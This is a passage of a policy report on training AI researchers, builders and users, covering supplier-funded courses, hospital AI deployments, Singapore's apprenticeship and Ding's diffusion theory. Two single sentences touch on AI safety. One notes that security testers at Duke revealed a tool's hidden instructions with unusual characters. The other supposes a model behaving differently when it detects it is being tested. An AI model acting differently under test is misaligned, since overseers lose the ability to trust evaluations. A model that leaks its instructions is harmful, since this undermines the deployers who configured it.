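Advocates of AI training often cite the 15% productivity gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among support agents, but that gain came from access to a tool that somebody had already fitted to the agents' work. A support agent who took an AI course at a company without such a tool would get none of that gain.

This situation may be common in Britain. Only one in six businesses was using AI in mid-2025, according to the government. More do now, but *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) reports that adoption remains shallow, with 25% of large firms using AI extensively, compared with 11% of small ones, and 26% of small organisations not using it at all. The 2 million trainees in small and medium-sized firms are therefore the most likely to finish a course and have nothing to apply it to.

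Free courses mainly remove the obstacles of cost and not knowing where to start. *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK* (Ameen, 2026), a briefing written in partnership with Skills England, argues that the main constraint is now capacity rather than awareness. If so, a hospital might gain more from giving nurses a paid hour to practise with its own summary tool than from sending them a link to another course.

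Skills England has since moved in this direction. The UK government's *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains* describes a guide and case studies that draw on more than 150 employers and recommend practical training integrated into work. Employers know a lot about what staff will accept and what fits around a shift, but their views are weaker evidence of whether staff became more accurate. In June 2026 the government also announced over £200 million to help businesses adopt AI, including £100 million to match British companies with British AI suppliers and give them practical support, according to its *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. That money could help trained workers more than further courses would, because it makes them more likely to have a use for their training.

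### Why technology companies teach for free

A company that sells AI has an interest in more people knowing how to use it. *Stellar Skills* (Menaguale, 2025), an economics paper from Princeton University, models the consequences of this interest when workers choose which technology to learn and firms choose which to adopt.

Suppose a business needs a computing platform and one specialist to run it. Supplier A charges £50,000 a year, and because few people know its system, a specialist costs £80,000. A rival platform costs £125,000 including the specialist, so the business chooses the rival. Supplier A then pays for free courses. More people learn its system, the specialist's wage falls to £70,000, and the total drops to £120,000. The business switches to A, which has won a customer without cutting its price. (The amounts are illustrative, but the steps are Menaguale's.)

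The same mechanism lets a dominant supplier charge more. If A raises its price, some businesses leave and demand for its specialists falls, which lowers their wages. The lower wages partly offset the price rise for businesses, so A loses fewer customers than it otherwise would.

Users may still be better off. In the model, a supplier with a more productive technology has a stronger reason to pay for training, so the subsidies tend to steer workers towards better systems. High profits also give suppliers more reason to finance training. Menaguale finds that stronger competition among suppliers lowers prices but can reduce spending on training, which sometimes leaves society worse off. The outcome depends on how readily workers and businesses move between technologies.

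Her evidence comes from Google's November 2015 release of TensorFlow, its software for building machine-learning models, for anyone to read and adapt. The release made it easier to learn skills used with Google's cloud computing service. Developers who knew TensorFlow were more than twice as likely to use Google's cloud at work. US job advertisements also suggest that more employers adopted Google's cloud after the release, with no comparable change for Amazon's or Microsoft's. Meanwhile, the extra pay for people with Google cloud skills fell.

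These results fit the theory, although Google could have won cloud customers for other reasons in the same years. TensorFlow was also a tool for programmers, who may spend months learning one company's system. Someone who learns to write clear instructions for Google's Gemini can immediately do the same for ChatGPT. Free courses in the literacy layer should therefore tie people to one supplier less tightly than Menaguale's model would suggest. Of the skills in the benchmark, automating tasks and adjusting settings probably transfer worst, because both depend on how a particular company designs its interface. Even if every skill transferred perfectly, a large supplier could still expect a share of any increase in AI use.

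Critics of AI Skills Boost think the tie is already too strong. Computer Weekly's *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, an article by ten academics and campaigners, points out that Skills England had benchmarked only 14 of the website's 595 courses, all from large American organisations. The article also reports that some other courses were ten years old or no longer existed, and that one misrepresented British copyright law. That course's creators said nobody had consulted them before listing it.

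Several of the same critics argue in *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) that company courses leave out people's rights, how to negotiate over AI at work, and whether to use it at all. They cite a Google slide, disclosed in a US court case, about winning schoolchildren as users: "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." Some of these critics run organisations that teach AI literacy and might benefit if the government moved its money. Their complaint is only partly fair to the benchmark, which covers when to rely on AI and when to use one's own judgement, but does not mention rights or negotiation. An AI supplier also has little reason to teach people when not to use its product.

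Company courses cost the government nothing, and the people who make a tool usually know first when it changes. In Raconteur's *The UK wants to train millions in AI*, the commentator Dobra-Kiel accepts that technology companies must be involved if training is to be relevant in practice, but thinks they should contribute to the curriculum without controlling it. One way to do that would be to let each company teach on its own product and have someone else set a test on a competitor's. For example, a nurse who learned on Microsoft's Copilot would have to notice that a patient's allergy is missing from a summary written by Google's Gemini.

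## Who builds and maintains AI systems, and how are they trained?

Before a nurse can check an AI summary, the applied layer of the workforce has to put a tool that writes summaries into service at her hospital. Two American hospital groups have described this work in detail. Duke University's hospitals built Scout, which answers a clinician's question about one patient's record and links each claim to the note or test result behind it. Scout took ten months from first trial to general release in July 2026 (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). ChatEHR, a similar tool at Stanford, took nearly two years from concept to release (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026).

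Both teams used language models that other companies had already trained, so they spent their time on other work. Both were also writing about their own product, which is a reason to be more cautious about the benefits they report than about the faults they admit.

### Putting one system into service

Choosing a task requires knowing what the model can do with real records. Stanford ran two small pilots in 2024 to test this and develop a process it could repeat for other tasks. One summarised patients' histories for three physicians in an ear, nose and throat clinic, and the other drafted shift summaries for nurses. About two thirds of the clinic summaries were usable, compared with one eighth of the nursing ones. The team discovered this difference between two similar-looking tasks because six nurses judged the drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness and possible harm.

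Preparing the data took a lot of engineering. Most of Stanford's records follow a standard format, but referrals and transplant records come in other formats, and the software has to assemble all of them while the clinician waits. For the most complex patients, assembling the record takes more than 95% of the response time, so a faster model would barely shorten the wait.

Engineers then had to connect the model to the software where staff work. Stanford's earlier chatbot was a separate website, so staff had to copy and paste from the chart, which limited its use. ChatEHR opens inside the record system, chooses a model according to the length of the record, and splits records that are too long for it. At Duke, engineers also had to control the model's cost. A typical search of a patient's whole history cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days, so the team removed the shortcut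 that searched everything.

The team needed clinicians most for testing. In April 2026, clinicians checking Scout's draft discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses described in words and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only someone who knew how clinicians write notes could see the mistake. Nobody had yet put a faulty summary into a patient's chart. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose, and later applied this rule for every Scout user.

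Securing Scout took up most of the first four months of 2026. Testers tried and failed to get one patient's data while working in another's record. But they found two problems that a nurse would have had little chance of finding. An early version relied on the hospital's record system to decide who could see which patient's record, without running its own check. A trick with unusual characters could also reveal more of Scout's hidden instructions than Duke intended.

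Duke required clinicians to finish an 11-minute course before they could use Scout. Among those who then used it, the median time between the course and first use was less than two days, so most had little time to forget what they had learned.

Teams keep testing and fixing AI systems after release. Stanford keeps test sets of patient records with clinician-approved answers, and reruns them whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. It also monitors errors in ordinary use. In late 2025, ChatEHR's summaries contained an average of 2.33 claims that the record did not support. In May 2026, Duke's engineers found that Scout's search could fail partway through, which could have let Scout write an answer without evidence. They moved the evidence check to immediately before the answer and added two automatic tests that run before every new version.

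| Step | What engineers do | What people who know the field do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Work out what is feasible and what it will cost | Say which work wastes time and what a good result looks like |
| Preparing data | Extract records and convert their formats | Decide which notes and dates matter |
| Connecting the model | Nearly all of it | Say where in the working day the output should appear |
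| Testing | Build and run the tests | Supply correct answers and spot plausible errors |
| Securing | Nearly all of it | Say who needs to see which records |
| Monitoring and repairing | Track faults, costs and changes of model | Report wrong answers and judge the corrections |

Some clinicians did a little building themselves by saving instructions in Scout for reuse, such as a standard way of summarising an admission. By August 2026, Scout's users had saved and used 752 of them. Duke requires more evidence as more people rely on an instruction. A clinician who is its only user just has to check each result, but an instruction shared by about six to 20 people needs at least 30 evaluated runs. Only two of the 752 had approval for the whole health system. Saved instructions let people who know medicine but not software build something useful, while engineers keep control of the underlying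 platform. Singapore's AI bilingual auditor is in much the same position as these clinicians.

Stanford pays about $1,500 a month to use the models in ChatEHR, less than one engineer's salary. The ChatEHR team includes software engineers, data scientists, product managers and people with clinical experience, and it works inside the IT department with the staff who run the network and the record system. The paper about ChatEHR has 57 authors. A small hospital could easily afford the models but might have no staff to connect them to its record system.

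### Is there a shortage of builders?

*Building talent and institutional readiness* (Ray, 2026), a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, argues that experienced practitioners who turn models into working systems are "as strategically important as the researchers who produce breakthroughs". The Special Competitive Studies Project, another American policy organisation, wants a "new middle-class of AI+X practitioners", where X is any other field. Its *Memorandum to President Trump on Talent* also calls for a dedicated group to deploy and maintain AI systems at scale.

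Ray and SCSP give researchers plenty of attention in their own proposals. Ray recommends a visa for AI innovators and longer work permits for people with AI doctorates, and SCSP wants research computing and more green cards for exceptional talent. Both also support apprenticeships, and Ray would expand community-college training. If practitioners are the neglected group, one reason may be that a visa for a famous scientist is easier to design than a career path for someone who keeps a hospital's software running. In 2023, however, practitioners were the only group for which Singapore set a target.

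Neither document measures a shortage. Ray says the United States lacks robust long-term data on AI talent and wants the government to publish an annual report. If builders were scarce, employers would struggle to fill their posts, and their pay would probably rise faster than that of similar workers. The figures from 2025 and 2026 do not isolate either effect:

- Ray cites LinkedIn data crediting AI with 1.3 million new jobs in 2024–25, but does not say how many involve building systems.
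- Singapore had more than 6,000 AI professionals in May 2025, according to EDB (2025), up from about 4,500 practitioners in 2023. Employers were clearly hiring, but a growing workforce is compatible with either a shortage or a good supply.
- Singapore's total of 208,000 tech jobs in 2023, which Rahayu Mahzam gives in *Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at AI Student Developer Conference*, is older and covers every kind of tech worker.

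Job advertisements used to be a better guide to demand for people who build AI systems. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, found that the share of American advertisements for science and technology jobs asking for machine learning or AI rose from 3.9% in 2007 to 20.4% in 2019. An employer who asked for machine learning in 2019 probably wanted someone who could build a model, but one who asks for "AI skills" in 2026 may want a marketing assistant who can use a chatbot. The number of advertisements asking for AI skills could therefore rise even if demand for builders stayed the same. The higher pay that the British government cites for people with AI skills has a similar weakness as evidence of demand for builders.

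The hospitals show that builders are essential, but these figures don't establish whether builders are scarcer than researchers. A labour ministry could find out by classifying vacancies by duty, with separate categories for maintaining AI systems and using AI tools, and recording how long each kind stays open.

### AI Singapore's apprenticeship

AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, began training people to build AI systems because it could not hire enough of them. In 2018 it had four AI engineers and data scientists and a goal of completing 100 projects for companies. Its first recruitment round drew more than 300 applications, ten of them from Singaporeans, and it hired one of those ten, according to the programme's creator in AI Singapore's *Reflecting on 5 Years of AIAP's Growth and Impact*. The AI Apprenticeship Programme (AIAP) took Singaporeans who had taught themselves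 machine learning but never finished a real project, and assigned them to the projects that AI Singapore had no staff for.

The apprenticeship originally lasted nine months. Apprentices spent the first two working through assignments with a mentor, without lectures. AI Singapore's *The AIAP (and 100E) Experience* describes this as a shock for many of them, because they knew the algorithms but had little experience of testing code, tracking changes to it or packaging it to run on another machine. Those skills are very important for a system like Scout, where engineers had to repair a fault without breaking anything else.

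For the other seven months, most apprentices built a system for a company. Each team had four to six full-time apprentices, an experienced engineer as mentor, and a project manager who looked after three or four teams. The company had to contribute at least S$75,000 in cash and S$126,000 in kind, so it had good reason to choose a problem it wanted solved. By May 2026, applicants could choose between six and nine months, with a stipend of S$4,000 a month, according to the National University of Singapore's notice *Information Session 2* (2026).

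The stipend costs S$24,000 to S$36,000 per apprentice, before the mentor's salary. Under the original terms, the company paid S$12,500 to S$18,750 in cash towards each apprentice's cost, depending on team size. Apprentices pay a fee of S$817.50, according to AI Singapore's *What are the financial and contractual obligations of AIAP?* The full public cost per person is unclear because the government's extra US$50 million for AI talent paid for both the apprenticeship's expansion and research fellowships.

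MDDI (2026) told parliament that the programme had trained over 400 people since 2018, and that over 85% took AI engineering-related jobs across the economy while the remaining 15% joined AI Singapore. Taken literally, that means every graduate found relevant work, but the programme advertises that over 90% move into AI roles within six months.

Kenneth Tiong, a member of parliament, asked how many graduates from each recent cohort AI Singapore had hired itself, and how the government knew that the placement rate reflected real market demand. MDDI (2026) referred him to the previous day's answer, which has no figures by cohort. Hiring 15% of graduates internally is not suspicious in itself, since the programme needs mentors. A bigger problem is that applicants must pass a technical assessment and an interview, and had often already studied AI on their own, so some would have found such jobs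 anyway. AI Singapore could estimate the programme's effect on employment by tracking applicants who narrowly failed the assessment.

*Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxEnterprise 2025* (Tan, 2025) describes one graduate, Jerald Han, a former civil engineer who joined the software company Patsnap after a nine-month apprenticeship and contributed to an AI agent product there within four months. His case shows what the apprenticeship can do for someone with experience in another industry, but it may not be typical, since a minister would naturally choose a success for a speech.

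The apprenticeship's main weakness is its small size. Five years after it began, its creator expected it would soon produce 100 to 150 graduates a year, but the total of just over 400 by early 2026 suggests it has fallen well short. Each new team needs a full-time mentor and a company with a suitable problem, and it is hard to find more of either.

In May 2025 Singapore's government announced about 400 more training places at AI Singapore over three years, and 400 at companies such as Microsoft and Singtel. The country then needed about 9,000 more AI practitioners to reach its target of 15,000. The new places could supply at most 9% of them, and fewer in practice, because some are for people who already work in AI. Other institutions run similar schemes. Singapore Institute of Technology's *Become an Industry-Ready AI Practitioner in 6 Months* describes one with two months of training, four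 months of projects and the same stipend.

### Training the teachers

The National Applied AI Consortium (NAAIC) reaches far more people by training the staff of American community colleges, who then teach students. These colleges offer mostly shorter and more practical courses than universities, often to adults who already work. Three of them, in Miami, Houston and the Phoenix area, lead the consortium, which the US National Science Foundation set up with a $2.8 million grant.

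In less than a year, NAAIC gave 7,000 hours of training to over 450 faculty members at 180 colleges, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New Talent Strategy Targets Industry Role in Federal AI Workforce*. If that figure adds up the hours each teacher spent learning, the average was about 16 hours per teacher. That could be enough for a computing lecturer to add a unit on connecting a language model to a database, but it would not prepare a business lecturer to teach engineers how to secure such a system. By comparison, AI Singapore's apprentices get roughly 1,500 hours over nine months.

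By August 2026 the consortium had trained more than 2,000 faculty and staff at over 300 institutions, as Jyotishi reports in *To build an AI-ready workforce, look beyond traditional universities* (2026). The NSF grant comes to about $1,400 per person trained. Penprase, in *How Community Colleges Are Becoming America's AI Talent Engine*, lists Google.org and the National Security Agency among the other funders, and technology companies supply some of the materials, so the full cost is higher.

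NAAIC hopes to have trained 10,000 faculty and reached a million students by 2027. At $1,400 per teacher and 100 students per teacher, that would be $14 a student. Any apprenticeship would cost far more, but "reached" is a weak measure. It may count a student who hears one lecture about AI in a nursing course as well as one who completes a two-year degree in applied AI. Jyotishi describes the work as expanding both AI literacy and technical education, so the million would include many future users of AI. He gives no figures for how many students have gone on to build or maintain AI systems.

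Jyotishi's think tank, New America, runs another community-college programme with NSF, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the argument for training teachers has wider support. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America*, a report on a January 2026 workshop of about 100 experts, concludes that funding has the most effect when it is spent on training staff at colleges, libraries and business advice centres, who can then help everyone else. The participants, who included Jyotishi, also thought this training was badly underfunded.

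### Degrees

Degrees are the slowest route. According to New America's *Community Colleges Unite to Scale AI Workforce Education*, community colleges in most US states offer some AI courses, from short certificates to associate's degrees, which normally take two years. Nearly half of the states also allow community colleges to award applied bachelor's degrees, which normally take four. Miami Dade College was the first US college to offer both degrees in applied AI. Singapore's universities are instead adding AI to their existing computing degrees.

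A degree gives students time to learn mathematics, statistics and software engineering, which apprentices must already know or learn in two months. But degree students give up years of full-time earnings. Tuition is a poor measure of the total cost because public money often covers part of it.

| | AI Singapore's apprenticeship | NAAIC | Degree in applied AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | People with some AI knowledge | College teachers and staff | Mostly new students |
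| Length | 6 or 9 months | About 16 hours each in the first year | 2 or 4 years |
| People trained | Over 400 since 2018 | More than 2,000 | No comparable total |
| Known cost per person | S$24,000–36,000 in stipends, plus mentoring | About US$1,400 from NSF | Unknown |
| Results | Over 85% in AI-related engineering jobs outside AI Singapore | No job outcomes for students | No job outcomes specific to AI |

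The apprenticeship spending produces a builder, while the NAAIC spending produces a teacher, who may not go on to train builders. A country with few good teachers might reasonably start with a consortium like NAAIC, and one with many self-taught programmers might start with apprenticeships.

### How quickly the skills date

Part of what people learn will soon be out of date, whichever route they take. Deming and Noray measured this by comparing American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They called a skill new if it was common in 2019 and had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. About 47% of computing and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. Demand for the programming language Python grew, while demand for Adobe Flash, once a standard tool for web animation, nearly disappeared.

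In technical jobs, employers asked people with 12 or more years of experience for new skills about as often as they asked entry-level workers. In other occupations, they asked experienced people for new skills less often than they asked beginners.

Deming and Noray explain the effect on pay with a simple model. In year *t* of a career, a worker earns

*w* × [*H* + (*t* − 1) × *a*] × (1 − Δ)^(*t* − 1)

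Here *w* is the going rate for the career, *H* is what the worker learned in education, *a* is what she learns each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Learning raises her pay, but changes in the job make some of her earlier learning useless.

An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose a nurse and an engineer both start with 100 units of skill and learn 10 more each year. The nurse's job changes by 2% a year and the engineer's by 4%, but engineering pays 40% more at the start. After ten years the nurse's earnings have risen by 63% and the engineer's by 33%. The engineer's pay has grown throughout and she still earns more, but her pay premium has shrunk from 40% to 14%.

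A 2018 draft of Deming and Noray's *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* found that the earnings premium for applied technical degrees fell by more than half within ten years, and this is the best-known version of the finding. RealClearPolicy's *Running Hard, But Not Keeping Up* (2020) gives the premium as 44% at age 24 and 14% at 35. The published version of Deming and Noray's paper reports a slower decline for computing and engineering graduates, from about 45% early in their careers to 33% by age 50. It reports a steeper fall, from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade, for people who work in technical jobs without a technical degree.

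The published article also shows that the decline is tied to technical jobs rather than technical degrees, since computing and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations saw their advantage grow with age. This gives people a reason to leave technical work, and many do. According to RealClearPolicy, 62.5% of people with applied technical degrees work in technical occupations at ages 23 to 24, but only about 41% do by age 50. A government that wants to maintain a fixed number of practitioners therefore has to keep replacing those who move into management or other fields.

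The earnings data end in 2017 and the advertisements in 2019, so they cannot show how quickly AI skills become outdated now, or whether coding agents will reduce the need for builders. Differences between two Singapore courses give some indication of how quickly the skills are changing. AI Singapore's older curriculum lists word embeddings and image-recognition networks, with language models as one item among several. The Singapore Institute of Technology's scheme teaches language models, retrieval (finding relevant documents for a model to use) and AI agents.

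Some skills stay useful for much longer. The fault Duke found in Scout's search came from a new kind of system in which AI agents look things up in several steps. But part of the fix was a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back, and programmers have used such tests for decades. A course that teaches testing, security and data handling alongside current tools should keep more of its value than one that teaches only the tools.

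Economists have made this argument for general education before. Deming and Noray cite work by Krueger and Kumar in which faster technological change strengthens the case for subsidising general over vocational education, because general education makes new technologies easier to learn. They also cite Hanushek and colleagues, who found that countries that strongly emphasised apprenticeships had lower unemployment among young people starting work but higher unemployment later in life. AI Singapore's scheme may avoid some of that risk, since many of its apprentices already have a degree or experience in another career.

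People with a good foundation can often retrain themselves at work, provided their employer has new systems for them to learn on, so not every engineer needs a new certificate every few years. Horton and Tambe found that when Apple announced it would no longer support Flash, demand for Flash programmers collapsed, but their wages did not fall because they quickly learned other skills.

A one-off credential is poor evidence of what someone can do several years later. Participants in the SeedAI workshop complained that AI credentials were multiplying without quality control, and that colleges revise their courses too slowly to keep up. Colleges could at least print the date and the tools covered on each certificate. A hospital assessing an experienced engineer would learn more from a recent example of a system she kept working when the supplier changed the model than from a certificate.

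## Should a country favour elite researchers or a broad skill base?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks engineers who do work such as keeping a hospital's AI tools running contribute more to a country's economic power than its star researchers do. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the US Senate's intelligence committee that discussions of technological strength usually start from innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new technology first. He wanted senators to give more weight to diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread and use new technology across its economy, wherever it was invented.

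His reasoning begins with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or the computer, which can improve most sectors of an economy but achieve little until people change how they work. The publisher O'Reilly gives an example from research by the economist Paul David. When factories first bought electric motors, they put one giant motor where the steam engine had stood and kept driving the same shafts and belts, so productivity barely rose. The gains came decades later, after engineers had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Every factory needed its layout redone, and a country with ten brilliant electrical scientists but few electrical engineers would have had too few people to do it.

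In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding concludes that when a country wants widespread adoption, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter". He argues against the "leading sector" theory, in which the country that dominates a new industry collects most of the profits and becomes the leading economy. That theory implies that a government should concentrate on its top scientists and try to keep their discoveries at home, but Ding thinks no country can keep a technology as basic as electricity to itself for long.

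He cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in OECD countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. This figure may overstate the importance of absorbing other people's ideas relative to having one's own, because most OECD countries are small, and a small country will import most of its ideas whatever it does. The share for the United States is presumably much lower.

Ding's broad skill base is the applied layer rather than the literacy layer. He told Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that he wants more people who can adapt an existing model to a particular business, for example by training it further on specialised data. A 20-minute course on writing instructions for a chatbot does not teach people to do this, so his theory gives little support to Britain's plan to train 10 million workers.

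### How the United States overtook Britain

Ding's main example of training engineers is American manufacturing between 1870 and 1914, which he describes in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). Britain, France and Germany were more advanced in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. American companies used machine tools in many more industries. They made sewing machines, bicycles and other products from standard parts, which workers could assemble without filing each part to fit. Productivity rose across the economy, and the United States overtook Britain.

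All of this required mechanical engineers, and the three main rivals trained them differently. Britain trained too few. The United States passed the Morrill Act of 1862, which funded colleges in every state to teach practical subjects, including the "mechanical arts". Ding says the number of universities grew from fewer than 20 to more than 100 within a few decades. (He presumably means those that taught engineering, since the country already had more than 20 colleges.) Private institutions such as the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia also trained engineers and worked with industry.

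Germany had plenty of mechanical engineers but fell short because its universities taught them more theory than practice and had weak links with factories, and its industries were slow to agree on common standards. This should worry any government that measures success by counting graduates. Japan could reach its target of 250,000 people a year with applied AI skills and still repeat Germany's mistake if companies don't know how to use those skills.

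Ding also cites Japan in the 1980s, when its companies won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and semiconductor components. The country reached about 90% of American productivity before stalling in the 1990s, which Ding blames partly on slow adoption of computers. Japan had excellent computing departments at a few universities but too few ordinary ones to train software engineers in large numbers, while the United States could also draw on immigrants.

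The reviewers of Ding's book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) disagree about how much this case proves. Wei and Solingen find it strong evidence, because the leading sector theory would have predicted a Japanese victory. Kang thinks Japan had too few people to overtake the United States and was unwilling to reform its economy, which grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replied that the challenge was real because Japan's output per person had peaked at around 85% of the American level. His reply answers Kang's point about population but not the one about reform.

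There have been too few great powers to separate the effect of engineers from everything else that differed between them. Ding's book also compares software skills and computer use in a larger group of countries, which makes a general link between skills and technology use more believable.

### The 2023 figures for China

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at producing new technology than at using it. The Soviet Union had the same problem, with outstanding scientists but a planned economy that could not spread computers. His main figures compare China with the United States.

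| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference, 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| Average world rank on innovation indicators, 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
| World rank for access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 83 | 16 |

To calculate the average ranks, Ding took indicators from the Global Innovation Index, a comparison of countries published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and sorted them into two groups. For example, he put the quality of a country's top three universities under innovation, and the strength of links between universities and businesses under diffusion.

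That choice favours large countries on innovation. A country of 1.4 billion people should find it easier than Denmark to have three excellent universities, whatever the quality of the rest. The United States, which is also large, ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. China ranks 33 places lower, so size probably explains some but not all of its gap.

The count of universities is better known but harder to interpret. A university qualifies if it has at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. Ding uses this as a minimum standard for AI education because raw numbers of computing graduates don't reflect how well they were taught. But the count would exclude a college that trains excellent engineers and publishes nothing, and include one with a single published professor and no AI course. The measure also assumes that good teaching requires researchers,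 so anyone who cites 29 against 159 as evidence for breadth concedes part of the case for a research layer.

Ding also had more direct evidence. AI applications often run on cloud services, and in 2018 American companies' average rate of cloud computing adoption was over 85%, more than double the Chinese rate. But only about 3% of American companies were using AI that year, according to a Census Bureau survey that Ding cites.

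### Where the theory is weakest

Ding limits his argument to economic growth and accepts that innovation may matter more for military power, prestige and control of supply chains. The first state to break into its enemy's communications, for example, could gain a great deal from the work of a few specialists, long before anyone else in its economy benefits. A government concerned mainly with war should therefore give more weight to elite researchers than one concerned mainly with wages, although an army can be the first to field a new system and still be slow to get it to most of its units.

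In his review, Drezner objects that historians can identify general-purpose technologies only afterwards, and that the benefits take decades, longer than politicians can wait. The first objection has little force for AI, which so many industries already use. The second is more serious, and Ding adds another political problem, which is that policies for spreading technology help a large and scattered group, while policies for a leading industry have fewer and more obvious winners. A company that hopes to hire a famous scientist with public money will lobby for it, but nobody lobbies for the small businesses that might employ better-trained technicians years later.

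Wei and Solingen point out that Ding does not specify in advance which kinds of training work. Ding accepts this and notes that successful forms have ranged from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to computer science degrees. A ministry convinced by his theory would still have to choose between an apprenticeship like Singapore's and a consortium like the one for American community colleges.

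The hardest objection is that software may spread too quickly for the historical pattern to hold. In the interview with Schneider and Hauser, co-host Teddy Collins suggested that a few experts at a few companies could build something that quickly reaches almost everyone, making broad technical knowledge less important. Ding conceded that his expectation that diffusion would take several decades might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world", but in a South China Morning Post interview reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he still expected a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades.

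Both could be right, because they measure different things. Access can spread fast, as the US Defense Department found with its chatbot. But a clerk who uses a chatbot to draft the same letters for the same approval process is in much the same position as the factory with one large electric motor. Redesigning the process still takes people who understand both the work and the technology.

### What China's progress says about diffusion

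In his 2023 testimony, Ding also repeated a forecast he had made with two co-authors that China trailed "years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models. His reasons included a shortage of advanced chips, political limits on speech and too little high-quality text in Chinese.

That forecast is out of date. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an efficient model close to the best American ones, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Chinese models now trail the American frontier by months.

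The forecast was about innovation capacity, so its failure does not refute what Ding said about diffusion. If Chinese companies had kept adopting technology at the old pace while Chinese laboratories caught up, the deficit would have grown. But Ding greatly underestimated the laboratories, and his evidence about companies comes from roughly the same period, so he could have underestimated the companies too.

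Better models may also make it easier for AI to spread through the economy. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and adapt the models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that these open models let Chinese companies deploy AI cheaply in factories, logistics and robotics. *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Guo and Xu, 2026) argues that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation will hold China back. A factory that cannot sell what it already makes has little reason to redesign its production line, even if the model is free. New data on how ordinary companies use AI would do more to settle this disagreement than another comparison of the two countries' best models.

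### Why a country might still need researchers

A country can download a foreign model without gaining the experience of the people who built it. Ding himself acknowledges that absorbing foreign innovations is difficult without this tacit knowledge, which experts have but rarely write down.

China's recent progress supports him on this point. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that much of that progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Even if that is true, extracting them took considerable skill. Many other countries had access to the same models and produced nothing comparable, partly because they lacked researchers and computing power.

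The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. Only 31 people contributed to all seven papers. A core of a few dozen researchers, with a few hundred colleagues and many chips, was apparently enough to bring a company close to the frontier. This is the best evidence that a very small elite can matter to a whole country, and it makes Japan's 2019 target of 100 top-class experts a year seem less strange.

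Researchers also teach. A lecturer who trains 50 engineers a year for 20 years adds 1,000 people to the applied layer, so counting her only as one researcher misses most of her value. But not all applied teaching needs a researcher, as AI Singapore's apprenticeship and Japan's short courses show. Researchers probably matter most in master's programmes, where the content changes quickly and somebody has to judge which new methods will last. This benefit depends on researchers staying in universities, since those who leave for companies usually stop teaching.

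The state also needs its own experts. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its new model never gives dangerous advice about doses. An official who has taken a literacy course can try a few questions. An engineer can run an existing test and report the score. A researcher is more likely to notice that the test is too easy, or that the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and to design a better test. A government without such experts has to take the company's word, and would struggle to write sensible rules for models it cannot evaluate.

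This argument is convincing, but it justifies only a small research layer. A national team for testing models might need 50 researchers, not 5,000, and small countries could share a team. They could also hire foreigners, although a government may not want to show foreign experts its most sensitive tests.

### Could an early lead grow?

The highest-stakes argument for favouring elite researchers is that an early lead in AI research could become permanent. In most technologies, a country that starts late can copy the leader. AI is unusual because it can help develop its successor, and it already does part of this work at leading laboratories.

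To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose country A's AI capability is 100 on some scale and country B is six months behind, at 71. If both double every year, after three years A is at 800 and B is at 566, still six months behind. But if A's models speed up its research so that its capability doubles every six months, A reaches 6,400 in those three years, while B still reaches only 566. At its own pace, B would need another three and a half years to reach 6,400.

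If this happened, B could not recover by training more engineers to use what it has. Wei and Solingen raise a related doubt about Ding's theory by asking whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate and could drive its own spread. Electricity did not improve the technology that generated it, so the history of electrification may be a poor guide to AI.

The example holds only if B cannot use A's advances. If A publishes its methods, sells access to its models or loses staff to B, then B's research speeds up too. China's progress since 2023 suggests that followers can still learn a lot from leaders. Leaders could make this harder by keeping their strongest models to themselves.

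Very few countries could enter such a race, since it takes enormous computing power as well as talent. Training another 50 AI researchers in Indonesia would not affect who wins. For the United States and China, the prospect of a compounding lead is a strong reason to spend more on elite research. Most other countries have better reasons to fund researchers, such as teaching and evaluation.

### American companies that use Chinese models

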